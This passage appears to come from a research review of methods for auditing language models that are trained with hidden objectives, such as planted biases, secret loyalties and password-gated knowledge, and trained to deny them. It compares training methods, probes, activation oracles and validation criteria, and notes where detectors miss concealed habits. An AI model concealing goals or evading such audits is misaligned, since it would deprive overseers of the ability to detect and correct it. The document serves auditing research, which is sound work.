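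The matched harmless fine-tune described earlier would control for a common shift. It should also cover the same topic as the objective's training data, such as sound financial advice for a model that learned to give risky advice. In the example, subtracting the change it causes would then leave only g. Each objective would need its own harmless fine-tune, because a shared one would create false overlap between the objectives, as the shared harmless prompts did for the categories of harmful request in the previous section.

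Grafting is another control. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* trained an adapter on the base model, before chat training, then added it to the chat model. The grafted models assigned an 18% probability to the Tyrell Corporation being real and kept 18.6 points of probe separation. If the overlap between two objectives shrank as much after grafting, that overlap would probably be damage from the training. However, the grafted Llama models initially showed their behaviours much less strongly, so researchers would have to match the strength of the behaviours before comparing models.

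Probes trained within one model avoid part of the problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a probe on true and false answers from the same model organism, so anything that fine-tuning added equally to every answer cancelled out. The finding that emergently misaligned models converge is more vulnerable to the problem because it relies on comparisons with the original model.

### One habit trained in five ways

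If a direction belonged only to the objective, the training method would not affect it. *The Model Organism Lottery* tested how much the method matters for three harmless habits: giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military conversations. The models have about a billion parameters, and the researchers did not train them to deny their habits.

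The researchers used seven training methods. Three used demonstrations, synthetic documents or *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. Another three mixed in an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, altered or added less than 2.5% of the preference data in the model's normal post-training, to imitate how a flaw might arise in practice. The researchers adjusted the amount of training so that each habit appeared about equally often with every method.

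The researchers then tried to identify the habits with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers. The table gives logit-lens results for the submarine habit in OLMo 2 1B. The last two columns show the share of decoded probability on words related to the habit when they compared each model's activations with a common ancestor's. They excluded the models trained on documents because the habit was too easy to spot in their ordinary output.

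| Training method | Mentions submarines when relevant | Trace at layer 14 | Trace at layer 15 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed data | 77.5% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| DPO | 74.9% | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed data | 76.6% | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations | 75.2% | 0.3% | 68.7% |

At the last layer, unmixed demonstrations left a trace 20 times as strong as integrated DPO did, although the two models mentioned submarines about equally often. One layer earlier, the same demonstrations left the weakest trace of the five methods, perhaps no more than noise. The ranking of the methods also changed between habits and sometimes between base models. Chance in training is unlikely to explain these differences, because shuffling the training data had little effect for the cake habit, the only one the researchers tested this way.

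The researchers then trained 96 new models to imitate the answers of other models, most of which had acquired their habits in training. The imitators showed the habits about as often as the trained models did, but activation oracles identified the habit only 16.3% of the time in the imitators, compared with 41.1% in the trained models. A model can therefore have a habit without most of the trace that the oracles had been reading. That trace may have come from the style of the original training data, which the imitators never saw. The imitators may also represent the habit in a form the oracles can't read.

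These experiments measured how easily tools could identify one habit, mostly while the model was not using it. They did not measure angles between the directions for different habits, and the direction active when a model uses its habit may depend less on training. The Lottery is therefore good evidence that how a trained model differs from the original can depend heavily on the training method, but only indirect evidence about the geometry of hidden objectives.

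The Lottery's results on mixing in unrelated data also conflict with those of Minder and colleagues. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing made the habit harder to identify in two, easier in two, and about as hard in four. One likely reason for the conflict is that the Lottery researchers kept the strength of the habit constant, while Minder and colleagues kept the number of documents constant and let the model learn less. The Lottery's document-trained models also saw fewer than 1,500 examples, so they may have had less overfitting for mixing to remove.

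### Checking more than the behaviour

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers usually check whether the behaviour is present but not what else the training changed. They propose three criteria:

- **Behaviour:** the model should show the behaviour when it is supposed to and not otherwise.
- **Ability:** it should keep the original model's knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation.
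- **Naturalness:** its written reasoning should be hard to tell from the original model's, and its activations on unrelated text should not reveal the objective.

All 11 earlier works they reviewed had measured the behaviour. Four had fully measured knowledge, only one had fully measured the naturalness of reasoning, only one had fully measured the naturalness of activations, and none had fully measured conversation. They list Anthropic's audit and AuditBench as measuring only behaviour. This slightly understates what AuditBench measured, since its appendix also checks for unintended behaviours and damage to instruction-following.

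Wang and colleagues first recommend using DPO instead of training on example answers. They tried both on models with planted medical biases, such as giving Asian patients lower doses, and DPO preserved more of the original model's medical accuracy for all three biases. They also advise against mixing in chat data, which made the written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. Their unmixed models already had almost no readable trace, so mixing had little to remove. This need not contradict Minder and colleagues, whose mixing experiments used synthetic documents. Wang and colleagues themselves found clear traces in the Lottery's cake models, which were trained on documents.

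The last recommendation is to merge the trained model back towards the original:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁,

where W₀ holds the original weights, W₁ the trained weights, and q is between 0 and 1. In a model biased by patients' age, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as without merging, but too weak at 0.6 or below. Merging probably does little for comparisons of direction, however. For a LoRA adapter, it just multiplies the weight change by q, which makes the change in activations smaller but leaves it pointing roughly the same way. Two models with a cosine of 0.8 because of a common training shift would still have a cosine of about 0.8.

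The validation scores can't be used as a correction factor either. The Jacobian lens revealed more about a racial bias in models with higher medical accuracy (correlation 0.49), but less about a gender bias in models that were better at conversation (−0.40). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these are only correlations.

### Ingredients the models have in common

*One base checkpoint* can make objectives look shared if they all use one of its existing features, or independent if it already represents their topics in well-separated directions. To control for this, researchers can train the same objectives into a different base model. Cosines between directions in two different models are meaningless, but researchers can check whether the same pairs of objectives overlap in both. A pattern that appears only in Llama would reflect that base model rather than the objectives themselves. Sheshadri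 and colleagues have released Qwen 3 14B versions of their AuditBench models, so this test is already possible.

A *low-rank adapter* (LoRA) may work largely by adding the same vector to every input. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared a rank-8 LoRA adapter with a simpler adapter that does only this. After training on the same data, the cosine between the two adapters' directions was 0.64, compared with 0.06 when the LoRA adapter had random weights. The vectors that the trained LoRA adapter added to individual inputs had an average cosine of 0.84 with the component common to all of them. The same figure was 0.66 for the random adapter, so some of this consistency across inputs does not come from training.

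A probe could detect such a push whether or not the model was pursuing its goal. Two objectives might then look shared because their adapters were trained on similar data and push in the same direction, or independent because the data differed and the adapters push in different directions. Researchers could check this by repeating the comparison at several adapter ranks and with full fine-tuning, using random adapters as a baseline. Adapters can't be the only problem, because the Lottery fine-tuned all the weights and still found large differences between training methods.

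A common set of denials could produce a false concealment signal. The same automated process wrote the non-revealing answers for every AuditBench behaviour, so the answers may share a style, and a direction found in all the models could represent that style rather than concealment. If the denials instead name the thing they deny, each goal might appear to have its own concealment signal. As a control, researchers could train a model with no hidden objective on the same denials, which would then be true. If its activations shift in the same way, the signal reflects the wording. Researchers could also have different models write the denials for different objectives.

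Researchers could also use AuditBench's separate adapters to test whether concealment carries over from one goal to another. They could combine the adapter that installs flattery with the one that conceals a secret loyalty. If the resulting model denied being a flatterer, concealment would have carried over. The result would need to be interpreted carefully, because the second adapter's training also included demonstrations of the loyalty.

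*The training method* can leave its own trace. The AuditBench documents all describe fictional evaluations of PRISM-4, while the demonstrations are conversations written by a version of Claude. Techniques that examine or alter activations raised an AI investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, but made almost no difference on their demonstration-trained counterparts. Unlike the Lottery, AuditBench did not match the strength of the behaviour across training methods, so the difference might partly reflect how strongly each model shows its behaviour.

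The comparison of AuditBench models suggested earlier would test this. Among the 28 Llama models with the same type of concealment training, 14 pairs have the same behaviour but different installation methods, and 182 pairs have different behaviours but the same installation method. Cosines should be higher in the first group if the directions depend mainly on the behaviour, and higher in the second if they depend mainly on the training. Another 182 pairs differ in both respects and would show how much overlap the base model, the PRISM-4 role and the denials produce by themselves. A high cosine in the first group could still come from a common topic, so the comparison would also need the same-topic control.

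None of these suites used reinforcement learning in which a model generates its own answers and learns from their scores. DPO is related, but it learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. Reinforcement learning might leave less of a trace because the model learns from text in its own style, much as an imitator learns from a model's ordinary answers rather than from artificial documents. To test this, researchers could train the same objective by reinforcement learning, match how strongly it shows to the existing models, and repeat the comparison.

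### Prompted and trained concealment

A prompt can make a model conceal something without changing its weights, so comparing prompted with trained concealment should show what training adds. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) made models hide what they knew about a topic, such as athletes or wars, unless the user gave a password. They then had these models write short stories on unrelated subjects and trained a classifier to distinguish them from stories by the original models.

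The classifier was 98% accurate on models trained to conceal knowledge and 63% accurate on prompted ones, and it did no better than chance on prompted models above 70 billion parameters. Ashok and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to damage from the training, which made the trained models write less fluently and repeat themselves more. The classifier recognised these models even though it had been trained only on other models and other hidden topics, but it may have been detecting the damage rather than a general sign of concealment. Testing it on a model trained in the same way for a purpose other than hiding knowledge would have shown whether it detected concealment at all.

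The classifier used text rather than activations, so this experiment provides no direct evidence about internal directions. It is still an example of a detector that works across models and topics, probably for a reason unrelated to what the models are hiding.

Prompted models are an imperfect substitute for trained ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* produced its three habits with prompts as well as training, and activation oracles identified the prompted habits more easily than most of the trained ones. The oracles may have been detecting the instruction itself, which influences the activations throughout the conversation. The prompted models showed their habits in up to 12.5% of unrelated conversations, which may also have made the habits easier to identify.
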